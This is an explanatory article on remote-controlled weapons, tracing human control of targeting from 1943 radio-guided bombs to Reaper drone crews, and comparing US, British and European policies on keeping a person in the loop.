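# Remote-controlled weapons and the policies that keep a person in control of targeting and attack

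## What it means to control a weapon from a distance

A remote-controlled weapon is one whose operator chooses the target and gives the command to fire from a distance, usually through a screen and controls. Armed drones are the best-known kind. The category also includes gun mounts that a soldier aims from inside a vehicle, armed border towers, ground robots with machine guns, and small attack drones whose pilots see through the drone's camera. Historically, these weapons range from the radio-guided bombs of 1943 to the attack drones of 2026.

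Over that time, software has taken on more of the operator's work, from keeping a camera pointed at a moving truck to steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. The United States, Britain and the European Parliament have made official commitments to keep people in control of targeting, but these differ in wording and legal force. Their practical effect depends on who makes each decision between the first sighting of a target and the shot.

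### The parts of the weapon

A tower-mounted gun turret controlled from a cabin some kilometres away is a system of five parts. The platform is the tower and its turning mount; other weapons use an aircraft, a boat or a tracked vehicle. The sensor is a camera beside the barrel, and a turret may also carry a thermal camera for the night and a laser that measures range. A data link, by cable, radio or satellite, connects the tower to the cabin. The cabin is the control station, where the operator sees the sensor picture and gives commands; for a small drone, the control station may be just a handheld set and a pair of goggles. The munition is a bullet, though other weapons may use a missile or a bomb.

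The link carries the picture to the cabin, along with the turret's bearing, the range and the state of the gun, and carries back commands to turn, zoom, arm and fire. Because signals are delayed in both directions, which is called latency, the operator sees a moving truck where it was a moment ago, and the gun fires a moment after the order. Jamming or a hill can also cut the link entirely, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the weapon then stops, returns home or continues with its last instruction.

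In some weapons, the platform and the munition are one object. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target, so every attack uses up the drone. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* describes the Altius-600, made by the American company Anduril, as a drone with exchangeable payloads, and one operator can run several of these drones from a single control station. It describes the Altius-600M and 700M as loitering munitions with explosive warheads.

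### From finding a target to striking it

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). NATO uses the same six steps.

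Suppose a drone is watching a road and, in the find step, a truck appears that might be a target. The commander has already set the crew's search priorities, and a military lawyer has advised on the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may open fire. The operator watches the screen, and software may flag anything that moves, but nobody has decided anything about the truck yet.

To fix the truck, the operator zooms in to establish what it is and exactly where. The result should be positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for all the American services, places identification at this stage, before anyone approves an attack. Software can combine the pictures and signals from several sensors and suggest what the object might be. The commander's staff can divert another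 aircraft for a second look. The lawyer has already given most of the advice for this stage, through the identification standard in the rules.

Software is well suited to tracking because it can keep the camera on the truck while the operator watches for changes, such as passengers getting in. The commander decides how long to keep the sensor on the truck when others may want to use it, and the lawyer has little to do unless the situation changes. If the truck disappears under a bridge, the crew must fix it again and perhaps find it again, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* points out. The next truck to come out may be a different one.

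In the fourth step, confusingly also called "target", the military decides whether to attack. Staff officers check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement and a list of places that forces must not strike. They estimate the harm to people nearby and choose a suitable weapon. Software may help rank targets. The lawyer advises, and the commander, or someone with the commander's authority, approves or refuses the attack. This can be the longest of the six steps.

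The operator then has to receive the order, understand it and fire. Identification continues during the engagement, so a change on the road can still stop the attack, and a lawyer may advise again if that happens. Software may time the shot and may also provide terminal guidance, steering the munition to the chosen target in the last part of its flight. In the assess step, the operator's camera shows what the munition hit, and software may help compare images from before and after the strike. The commander then decides whether to strike again. If there are signs of civilian harm, the lawyers become involved again.

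An armed drone can reduce the number of people involved in an attack because it carries both the camera and the missile. Under U.S. Department of Defense joint doctrine, one aircraft may complete the whole sequence, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The U.S. Air Force wants the post with the best information to hold the authority to engage, and it lets commanders delegate that authority to aircrews along with the criteria for release. For certain sensitive targets, the authority is held at a level above the commander of the whole joint force. So "the operator chose the target" is often shorthand, since the operator may instead have received the target from a headquarters and confirmed that it matched what was on the screen.

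### In, on and out of the loop

Most policies on human control concern two tasks in this sequence, selecting a target and attacking it, which are known in the debate as the critical functions. The example of a truck coming up the road towards the turret on its tower shows what it means to hand them over.

With a human in the loop, a remote-controlled turret cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. Software may spot a truck, draw a box round it and keep the gun trained on it, but the operator still has to decide that the truck is a target and order the shot. If the operator falls asleep or the link drops, the gun does not fire.

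With a human on the loop, the software can classify a truck as hostile and open fire by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. If the operator is asleep, the attack goes ahead, whereas a system that needs the operator's approval would not fire.

A human is out of the loop when no person is involved or the person involved has no means of stepping in. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general, gave *Task & Purpose* reporter Schogol the example of a weapon that fires automatically when a sensor detects movement. Weapons of roughly this sort are older than the current argument about AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, cites as an early case the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s.

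The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the terms used in US policy to the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon system (human in the loop) engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system (human out of the loop) can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system (human on the loop) can do the same, but a person can intervene. US policy therefore classes the supervised turret as an autonomous weapon, even though a person can stop it.

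The match is imperfect because a semi-autonomous weapon need not wait for a person to point at each object. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that defines these categories, the operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a class, such as every tank of one model. Software may also decide when to fire. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, so the person's choice is based on outdated information about a group that no longer exists. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one.

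Whether a person steers a weapon is a separate question from whether a person chooses its targets. Anduril's YFQ-44A, a jet-powered combat drone, made its first flight in October 2025 with an operator supervising but nobody working a stick and throttle, Janes (2025) reported. A person could still choose the targets of an aircraft that flies this way. The US Air Force's software standard separates flying the aircraft from running the mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes a demonstration that Anduril staged for journalists, in which an interceptor drone located an enemy fighter by itself and fired only after a person on the ground gave permission. Conversely, a soldier could steer a robot by hand while its gun selects targets automatically.

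### What a machine can do and what its users allow

A single weapon may fit the American definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon, because the first describes an ability and the second a purpose. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected.

Just Security concludes that Anduril's Altius drone could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one. Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* quotes the company as advertising "autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition and collaborative teaming" when it introduced the armed versions. Anduril has marketed the drone as able to run an entire mission with an operator "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises. But its chief executive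 said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final decision.

*Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), published by The War Zone, reports the same account from Anduril, that a person orders each strike and onboard software flies the final part. In a 2023 demonstration, one soldier ran a pair of drones, an unarmed Altius-600 to search and an armed 600M to strike. The drones searched for signals and found a surface-to-air missile site. The soldier marked it as hostile and authorised the strike, and the software then sent the unarmed drone to look at the damage without further orders. The machines did nearly everything apart from those two decisions. Whether the decisions amount to control depends on how much the soldier knew about the site when making them, which the demonstration does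 not show.

All of this is the maker's account, and the product's record is mixed. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 after drones lost communication and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Anduril replies that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports two crashes in tests within a month. Lost links affect control because an operator's approval has to travel over the data link, so an army under heavy jamming has a strong reason to let the software complete an attack without the operator.

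If settings and procedure determine whether a person must approve an attack, users can remove that requirement without building a new weapon, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether they have. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this, and Just Security treats the case as unresolved.

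### The law an operator applies, and three standards for control

The law of war binds the people who plan and carry out an attack, wherever they sit. The U.S. Department of Defense names distinction and proportionality among its basic principles for targeting, and treats precautions in attack alongside them. For someone at a control station the three come down to this:

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. The operator has to know what the truck is.
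- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The operator has to know who is near the truck, and the commander what destroying it is worth.
- Precautions: do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The operator has to keep looking, and needs some way to stop.

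Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that the right target is attacked. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but still argues that in close ground combat a machine should inform the decision and not make it. His account is better evidence for the value of such software than for leaving the decision to a person. It is a single case and involved no remote-controlled weapon, but the judgment of an operator at a control station is also only as good as the information that reaches them.

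Governments use different terms for what they want from that person. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise the judgment the situation calls for. Since 2022, the British standard for weapons that identify, select and attack targets has been "context-appropriate human involvement," which can take different forms depending on the circumstances. The European Parliament and many states use "meaningful human control," which makes control the test but has no single agreed definition.

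Human judgment and meaningful human control are different standards, though people use the terms interchangeably. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets, but few who demand meaningful human control would accept that. The Congressional Research Service states that human judgment, as US policy uses the term, does not require manual control of the weapon. Officials sometimes describe the policy more loosely. In June 2026, while the Defense Department's directive was under review on the president's orders, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a department official as saying that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Yet the directive sets out how the department may approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further action by an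 operator.

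## Radio-guided bombs and armed test drones, 1943 to 2000

No computer in 1943 could pick a target, so the first remote-controlled weapons needed a human in the loop. Operators often lost control of them because the picture was poor or the link failed, and they usually had to stay close enough to the target to be shot at.

### Steering a bomb by eye

The German air force wanted guided bombs because its crews could not hit ships safely. Bombers flying level at high altitude were fairly safe but missed. Dive bombers were accurate, but over England in 1940 they were easy targets for fighters and guns, as Bogart (1980) recounts in *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II*. Two German guided bombs reached combat in the summer of 1943. The Hs 293 was a small winged bomb with a rocket motor, meant for merchant ships and light warships. The Fritz X had no motor, weighed over 3,000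 pounds and could pierce a battleship's deck.

The operator of either weapon sat in the bomber that had dropped it and watched it fly. A flare in the bomb's tail, or a lamp at night, showed him where it was, and he moved a joystick to keep the light lined up with the target ship. His radio commands went to a receiver in the bomb, which moved its control surfaces. Naval Gazing's *The German Guided Bombs Part 1* (2019) explains that each command moved most of these surfaces as far as they could go, so the bomb approached in wide curves and hitting the ship took an experienced operator. Low cloud could prevent an attack.

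Guiding the bomb limited how the bomber could fly. According to Cox's *Fritz X* (2018), the operator had to see both bomb and target for the whole flight, and the pilot had to fly straight and level meanwhile, which made fighter aircraft the best defence. The National WWII Museum's *Hitler's Precision-Guided Bombs* adds that after releasing a Fritz X, the pilot climbed and throttled back to help the operator follow the bomb. The Hs 293's operator sat on the right of the cabin, so the crew had to attack from the ship's port side while flying in the same direction as the ship, according to Monash University's *Henschel Hs 293*.

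On 9 September 1943, German aircraft attacked the Italian fleet with Fritz X radio-guided bombs as it sailed to Allied ports after Italy's armistice. The Italian gunners at first held their fire because they mistook the aircraft for the air cover the Allies had promised. When they opened fire, the bombers were too high to reach. Two bombs hit the battleship Roma seven minutes apart, and the ship sank within about half an hour of the first hit, killing 1,393 sailors.

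Estimates of the usual success rate vary. An article in C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine, estimated that nearly half the bombs launched around the Salerno landings in September 1943 hit their targets or did damage with near misses. The National WWII Museum gives the Fritz X a success rate of about 20 per cent. The higher figure includes near misses and comes from the weeks before jamming worked, so the two may not conflict.

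### Jamming, and two ways around it

Allied navies first jammed frequencies near 20 megahertz, where prisoners' reports suggested the control signals lay. According to C.I.C., this "seemed to improve morale without affecting the accuracy of the missiles". Two American destroyer escorts then sailed with Mediterranean convoys to listen for the signals. On 6 November, off Algeria, they picked up signals between 48 and 50 megahertz just as lookouts saw bombs being launched. They rebuilt their jammers for that band, and during a heavy attack on 26 November men on deck saw several bombs go out of control. Another Hs 293 sank the troopship Rohna that day, killing more than a thousand American soldiers.

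A bomb flew for less than a minute, so jamming crews trained to find its signal and interfere within fifteen seconds. Later research puts the hit rate at Anzio in early 1944 at about the same level as at Salerno, although the navy's magazine, judging the navy's own equipment, credits the crews with sharply reducing hits there. The fall in the hit rate after April 1944 is clearer. German crews launched some twenty bombs at the beachhead in southern France that August, and one hit a ship. Jamming does not explain the whole fall, because Allied fighters were also keeping the bombers away by then.

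One way to avoid jamming is to send the commands by wire. Later operational Fritz X bombs did this, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German "Fritz X" Guided Bomb* (2011), though a wire-guided version of the Hs 293 never entered service. Another way is to let the weapon finish the attack without its operator. Engineers had this idea by October 1914, when the US Navy tested a radio-controlled surface craft. The USS Dolphin tried to disrupt the craft's control signals but had no success until it was within 250 feet. According to the history on earlyradiohistory.us, the craft could then have held its course by gyroscope or switched to seeking the target itself. Both methods have returned in Ukraine, where some attack drones trail a fibre-optic cable and others steer themselves in the final part of the attack.

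### The Goliath and its cable

The German army's Goliath was a tracked vehicle, about five feet long, that carried explosives towards a tank or bunker and blew up with them. Its operator controlled it from a panel through a three-core cable, which unwound behind the vehicle for up to 2,000 feet. He could drive it forward, turn it left or right, and set off the charge with a switch. The version with a petrol engine could not reverse.

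Nobody could jam the Goliath's control cable, but shellfire could cut it, and often did on the Normandy beaches. The operator had no camera, so he had to stay within sight of both the vehicle and the target while the slow, thinly armoured Goliath made its approach. *Remote-Controlled Demolition Vehicles* (1944), an American guide to enemy equipment in the Intelligence Bulletin, listed the need for a direct view as a drawback. The U.S. War Department's *Handbook on German Military Forces* (1945) judged such vehicles unsuccessful because rifle and machine-gun fire usually stopped them. It was almost as critical of the larger B-IV, which a driver took close to the target before climbing out and steering it on by radio. German factories nevertheless built more than 7,500 Goliaths.

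### Television from a following aircraft

A camera on the weapon let the operator attack without seeing the weapon or the target directly. The US Navy's TDR-1 was a cheap twin-engined drone of pressed wood over a steel frame, with a television camera in the nose and usually a 2,000-pound bomb. A ground crew launched it, and the pilot of an Avenger torpedo bomber took over in the air. He then passed control to a man in his rear cockpit, who flew the attack by radio, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *TDR-1 Edna III*. The Avenger stayed 8 to 12 kilometres outside the ground defences, according to Griffith University. This made the controller safer than one guiding a Fritz X, although he still had to fly most of the way to the target.

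The controller saw a crude green picture on a five-inch screen. A Navy review, quoted in Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike*, concluded that the drone could make precision attacks on targets of "sufficient size and sufficient definition as to be visible in the television screen". The Navy accordingly chose beached ships, gun positions, supply caves, a causeway and a lighthouse. All were stationary, and planners had picked them before take-off. The controller had to recognise a place he already expected to see, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar truck is a lawful target.

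Combat began on 27 September 1944, when two of four drones struck a beached merchant ship that carried anti-aircraft guns. The unit's war diary, reproduced in Pacific Wrecks' *Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1)*, records losses and failures on later missions. On 5 October, the unit lost two of its four drones before they reached Rabaul, apparently because of interference on the control frequencies, which may have been jamming. On 9 October, Japanese gunners shot down two drones and perhaps a third. On 15 October, the picture failed in three drones, the fourth broke down on the way, and none hit the target.

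The accounts disagree about the number of hits, mainly because some count arrivals as hits. Pacific Wrecks' *October 26, 1944* gives 46 drones expended and 29 that reached their target areas, and the hits it lists add up to 18, the same total given in the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Naval Aviation News' *Armed Robots* (1973) calls all 29 "on target", while the Naval History and Heritage Command reports 50 launches and 31 hits. Air & Space magazine says that 15 of the 46 never reached their objective, which leaves 31, so the Command's 31 hits may be arrivals. Eighteen hits from 46 drones is about 39 per cent, a respectable rate for 1944 against stationary targets.

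The Navy had cancelled the programme before these missions began. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* attributes the cancellation to delays, mediocre tests and the success of conventional weapons in the Pacific, where crewed American aircraft were by then winning without remote-controlled weapons.

In Europe the Navy tried the same technique with old bombers full of explosives, but it had no time to fit equipment for take-off without a pilot, so a pilot had to get each one into the air, set the controls and parachute out. On 12 August 1944 the explosives in one bomber went off too soon and killed both men aboard, including Joseph P. Kennedy Jr, brother of the future president. On 3 September another bomber reached the German island of Helgoland. An officer watching its television picture from a few miles away could make out streetcars, barracks windows and people running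 for cover. Anti-aircraft fire knocked out the camera just before the bomber hit the target.

### Missiles on wires and missiles with cameras

Cold War armies used anti-tank missiles that, like the Goliath, were controlled through a cable. The Soviet Sagger, which Egyptian infantry fired at Israeli tanks in 1973, unreeled a thin wire as it flew. The gunner followed the missile by eye and steered it with a joystick, much as the German bomber crews had done. The missile took close to half a minute to reach its full range of about three kilometres. If Israeli fire made the gunner duck during that time, it usually missed.

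With the American TOW missile, in service from 1970, the gunner no longer had to steer. He kept a sight on the tank while electronics in the launcher measured how far the missile had strayed and sent corrections down the wire. But he had to keep the sight on the tank until impact, and the wire still limited the range.

The US Navy first used the Walleye, a television-guided glide bomb, in Vietnam in 1967. The pilot set the camera's aiming mark on a spot with strong contrast, such as the edge of a bridge, and locked it there. After release, the bomb followed that spot by itself and the pilot could turn away. He had chosen the target, but he could no longer correct a bad lock or call off the attack. Later versions had a data link that let a crew member watch the picture and move the aiming point in flight. This restored some control, but it relied on a radio signal, as earlier radio-guided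 bombs had.

Laser-guided bombs, which home on a laser spot that someone holds on the target, did better than either. Nearly half of them hit from the first combat trials in 1968 onward, and they typically landed within 10 to 15 feet of the aiming point, according to *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007). They needed clear air, but they let a crewed aircraft do most of what the designers of the TDR-1 had wanted from a drone.

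### The Firebee trials and the thirty-year gap

After the Second World War, American drones were used mainly as gunnery targets and later for reconnaissance, although the US briefly used radio-controlled fighters against North Korean targets in 1952. The jet-powered Firebee served both purposes and flew thousands of photographic missions during the Vietnam War. The US Air Force tried arming it in 1971, and on 14 December a Firebee launched a Maverick missile that hit its target at a test range in California.

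The operator flew the drone remotely using a television camera in its nose. The Maverick missile had its own camera, which the operator used to find the target and lock the missile onto it before commanding it to fire. After launch the missile homed on the locked image by itself, so losing the link could no longer make it miss. With many armed drones, the operator still selects the target and the missile guides itself after launch.

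Expectations for drones were high for a while. An Air Force general quoted by Naval Aviation News imagined drones armed with guns, rockets and missiles, or cheap enough to fly into the target. In *The Robot Air Force*, Dickson expected military pilots of the 1980s to choose a remotely piloted aircraft for each job as a golfer chooses a club. He pointed to the savings from leaving out ejector seats, oxygen and armour.

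Several things stopped this from happening. The radio link worked only along a line of sight, so controllers had to follow in another aircraft or rely on a relay, and the Soviet forces that the United States expected to fight in Europe were well equipped for jamming. The Firebee also flew too fast to search for targets. Its operator saw a narrow view of the ground for a few seconds, which was enough for a known radar site but of little use for finding a truck. A transport aircraft had to carry each drone into the air, and a helicopter usually had to catch it as it came down by parachute. After the Vietnam War ended, the work lost its urgency and much of its funding, and the Air Force closed its drone units by the end of the 1970s.

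Pilots' attitudes probably mattered too. Watts argues that fighter pilots, proud of their skill at dive bombing, found reasons to ignore laser-guided bombs, and that the Air Force fully embraced them only in 1991. His argument is about bombs, but a service that took two decades to accept them was unlikely to adopt unpiloted aircraft quickly. Still, the link between operator and drone and the short time a drone could spend over its target seem to have been bigger obstacles. Satellite communications and a slow drone that could circle for most of a day removed both in the 1990s, and the Air Force armed the Predator in 2001.

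### Phalanx and Harpy: targets chosen by sensor

While armed drones made little progress, two other weapons avoided the difficulties operators faced by selecting targets without them. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service from 1980, is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship from anti-ship missiles. A missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react, too little time to study a screen and approve a shot. In automatic mode, the gun's radar searches for approaching objects, and its computer determines from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship. The gun then aims, fires and corrects its aim by tracking its bullets.

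The crew decide when to switch on the automatic mode and can stop the gun, so a human is on the loop. Phalanx is also limited to short range and to fast objects heading for the ship, but these limits do not prevent every mistake. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse radar. The chaff came from the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds hit the battleship.

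The Israeli anti-radar drone Harpy attacks without an operator. Before launch, its crew program it with the area to search and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The drone flies there, circles until its receiver detects a matching signal, and dives on the source. It needs no television picture or command link, and its crew can be hundreds of kilometres away. But the drone detects only that a radar of a certain type is transmitting, not who is near it. If the crew learned after launch that civilians were there, they could not recall the original Harpy.

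## How a Predator or Reaper crew finds a target and fires, from 2001

The Predator began as an unarmed spy plane. The American company General Atomics first flew it in July 1994. It weighed less than a small car and cruised at about 80 knots, driven by a four-cylinder piston engine and a propeller at its tail. It sent live video to a crew on the ground. The Reaper, its larger successor, works much the same way. Both can carry missiles, and both keep a human in the loop because a person must fire them.

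### From camera to missile

During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, Predators could fly below the clouds and find Serbian vehicles but could not attack them. Controllers in Italy watched the video and tried to describe each vehicle's location by radio to pilots who were flying above 15,000 feet and could not see the video. This rarely worked. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) recounts that in April the US Air Force gave Big Safari, its office for urgent purchases, three weeks to fit the Predator with a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. On 2 June a Predator's sensor operator tracked a military vehicle into a garage or barn and held the laser on the building while an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it. The war was effectively over the next day. The Air Force then removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement.

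General John Jumper, who had commanded US air forces in Europe during that war, ordered Big Safari in June 2000 to arm the Predator with the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile that homes on the spot where the crew points a laser. An officer from the Aeronautical Systems Center, a separate Air Force development organisation, had also presented a small satellite-guided bomb and a miniature cruise missile called the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, but both were years from production. Factories had already built thousands of Hellfires, and at 100 pounds the missile was light enough for the Predator's wing. The Air Force seems to have chosen the Hellfire for its weight and availability, not for its laser guidance.

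The hunt for Osama bin Laden made arming the Predator more urgent. In September 2000 an unarmed Predator over Afghanistan twice filmed a man believed to be him. The second time, no submarine was in position to launch cruise missiles. Engineers had to work out whether launching a missile would tear off the drone's wing, and Pentagon officials had to decide whether an armed drone counted as a ground-launched cruise missile under a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union. The treaty question delayed the work for more than nine weeks, until officials decided in December that an armed drone did not count. On 16 February 2001 a Predator launched a Hellfire without a warhead at a tank on a test range in Nevada. The missile followed a laser aimed from the ground and hit the turret about six inches from the centre. Five days later the crew guided a live missile with the drone's own laser.

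The first strike in combat came on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. A crew in a control station in the CIA's car park in Virginia followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar from Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, decided to attack and ordered the crew to fire. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumably bodyguards.

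The Reaper became operational in October 2007, and the U.S. Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. According to the Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2012), the Reaper can fly at up to 50,000 feet and carries Hellfires and laser-guided and satellite-guided bombs. Another Air Force fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper Unmanned Aircraft System*, gives its primary mission as "persistent hunter-killer against emerging targets" and lists surveillance as the alternate. In practice, crews spend far more time watching than shooting. By late 2013, British Reapers had flown more than 54,000 hours and released 460 weapons, or about one every 117 hours.

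### The control station

The Royal Air Force first let journalists into its Reaper control stations at Waddington, in eastern England, in late 2013. AIN's *Remote Control Is How The British Fly the Armed Reaper UAV* (2014), based on that visit, describes two cabins, each the size of a 40-foot shipping container, side by side in a fenced-off part of a hangar. The pilot and the sensor operator sat next to each other at one end of each cabin, in front of 14 screens showing the camera picture, the state of the aircraft and its engine, digital maps, satellite images and intelligence reports. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, while the sensor operator points the camera and the laser.

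The mission intelligence coordinator sat at the other end of the cabin, behind a bank of processors, with seven more screens. The coordinator compares what the camera shows with reports from elsewhere. The US Air Force counts only the pilot and the sensor operator as the Reaper's crew, but American crews also work with a coordinator.

Mark Pestana, who flew an unarmed Reaper for NASA, describes the pilot's controls in *Flying Unmanned Aircraft*. He had a stick, a throttle and rudder pedals, as in an ordinary cockpit, but he worked almost everything else through a keyboard, a trackball and menus. His two information screens had more than 60 pages between them, and each screen showed one page at a time. To turn on the fuel heater, pilots had to choose "disable" for a function called "fuel heat inhibit", until the maker changed this to a plain on and off. Pestana points out that a pilot searching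 through menus is not looking at the flight display. People also walked in and out of his control station, and telephones sometimes rang during landings.

A Reaper crew is in contact with many people outside the cabin. At Waddington, all three crew members could speak directly to troops in Afghanistan. A supervisor in an operations room could reach commanders in Afghanistan and legal advisers at the air force's headquarters in Britain. Crews and headquarters also exchange typed messages in chat rooms, which keep a written record but give the crew more to read.

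People outside the crew can also watch the aircraft's video. In November 2001 Big Safari fitted AC-130 gunships with receivers for Predator video, so that their crews could work out where to aim before people below heard the engines. A month later a Special Forces soldier, Christopher Manuel, visited the office to ask whether troops about to search caves could have receivers too. In early January he was testing one the size of a shoebox. Soldiers who can see the video can tell a distant crew that it is looking at the wrong building, which they could not do from the crew's description alone.

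### Remote split operations and the delay

Two crews share most Reaper flights. A local crew at an airfield near the war zone handles take-off and landing, using a radio link that needs a clear line of sight between the ground aerial and the aircraft. A distant crew, often in Nevada or England, flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The US Air Force calls this remote split operations. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* lists the advantages as fewer people sent abroad, simpler supply, and control of many flights from one place.

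The arrangement grew out of the search for bin Laden. For the unarmed flights of 2000, the distant crew sat in a third country, more than 3,000 miles from Afghanistan, because their aerial had to be within reach of the same satellite as the drone. American officials had several reasons not to run missile strikes from another country, so a consultant to Big Safari sent the drone's signal through the satellite to an aerial in Europe, then under the Atlantic by fibre-optic cable. Whittle writes that other experts had insisted this would never work. The Predator switched from the direct link to the satellite about 150 miles from its base.

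Distance delays the signals between the pilot and the aircraft. A satellite that stays above one point on the equator orbits at about 22,000 miles, and a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down again (Dougherty, Hill and Moore, *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena*, 2002). Equipment that compresses, encrypts and forwards the video adds more delay. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre) gives a typical range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in each direction. At Waddington, the picture from Afghanistan arrived one second late. When a pilot reacts to something on the screen, the delay in the incoming picture and the delay in the outgoing command add up to as much as two seconds.

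A delay of a second or two hardly matters when the aircraft is circling at altitude, but it can cause a crash in a crosswind landing. The pilot corrects a drift, sees no change and corrects again, and then both corrections take effect at once. Thirtyacre found similar overshooting when 29 fighter pilots flew 348 simulated dogfights with various delays. They rolled past the angle they wanted and had trouble controlling their speed once the round-trip delay reached three-quarters of a second. The experiment shows how quickly skilled pilots lose precision on a delayed link, although a Reaper does not dogfight. The RAF therefore sent only its more experienced pilots to fly take-offs and landings at Kandahar.

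Satellites in low orbit could cut the delay. General Atomics and the Air National Guard flew a Reaper using such satellites in December 2022. The company reported a significant reduction, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023), but gave no figure. The signal's travel time alone would be less than a tenth of a second.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose an army unit has reports of a man who plants roadside bombs, and he has just got into a white car. The unit nominates him as a target. A headquarters may also nominate a target, or the crew may find one. The commander who controls the drone can stop the process at this point by refusing the request or sending the drone elsewhere.

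The crew then watches the car, sometimes for hours. The sensor operator keeps the camera on it, and the intelligence coordinator checks whether the driver's movements fit the reports. British crews stayed on the job for two and a half to three years, while Tornado jet crews went to Afghanistan for six months at a time. One sensor operator told AIN's reporter that he had learned to tell an insurgent burying a bomb from a farmer digging a water channel. While the crew watches, anyone viewing the video can raise a doubt, and the commander can abandon the target.

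The crew must next positively identify both the car and the man inside it. Under the British rules described at Waddington, crews presume that any person or place is civilian unless they have clear evidence otherwise. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* reproduces an answer in which the government says commanders must also do "everything feasible" to verify a military target. If the crew loses sight of the car in a covered market, the pilot, the sensor operator or the coordinator can stop the attack by saying so.

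The commander's staff also estimates the harm to civilians, based on the weapon, the direction of the attack, nearby buildings and the people the crew has counted. The commander can refuse the strike, choose a smaller weapon or wait until the target reaches an empty stretch of road. The British rules were stricter than the legal test of proportionality and allowed a shot only if the crew expected no civilian casualties. On 25 March 2011, however, a British Reaper attacked two pickup trucks and killed four Afghan civilians along with two insurgents. Investigators from the NATO-led force concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules. The camera cannot show who is under the roof of a truck, so a crew can be wrong even when it sincerely expects no civilian casualties.

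A legal adviser may comment on the identification and the estimate. A commander would need a good reason to overrule the adviser's objection, but the decision remains with the commander.

The crew then needs clearance to fire. It may come from a headquarters or, when friendly troops are close by, from a controller on the ground trained to direct air attacks. Either can withdraw the clearance by calling an abort. Even with clearance, the pilot can still hold fire if something changes, such as a child getting into the car.

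Once the crew has clearance, the pilot and the sensor operator go through a checklist to confirm that they have selected the right weapon, that the missile is ready and that the laser works. Either can stop if an item fails. The checklist catches technical mistakes, but it doesn't test whether the crew has identified the car correctly.

The sensor operator marks the car with the laser, and the pilot pulls the trigger. Either can stop the attack, the pilot by not firing and the sensor operator by reporting that the laser is no longer on the target. Forces News' *Reaper drone and analyst behind RAF's lethal unmanned aerial weapon* reports that the decision to fire involves several people, including a data analyst.

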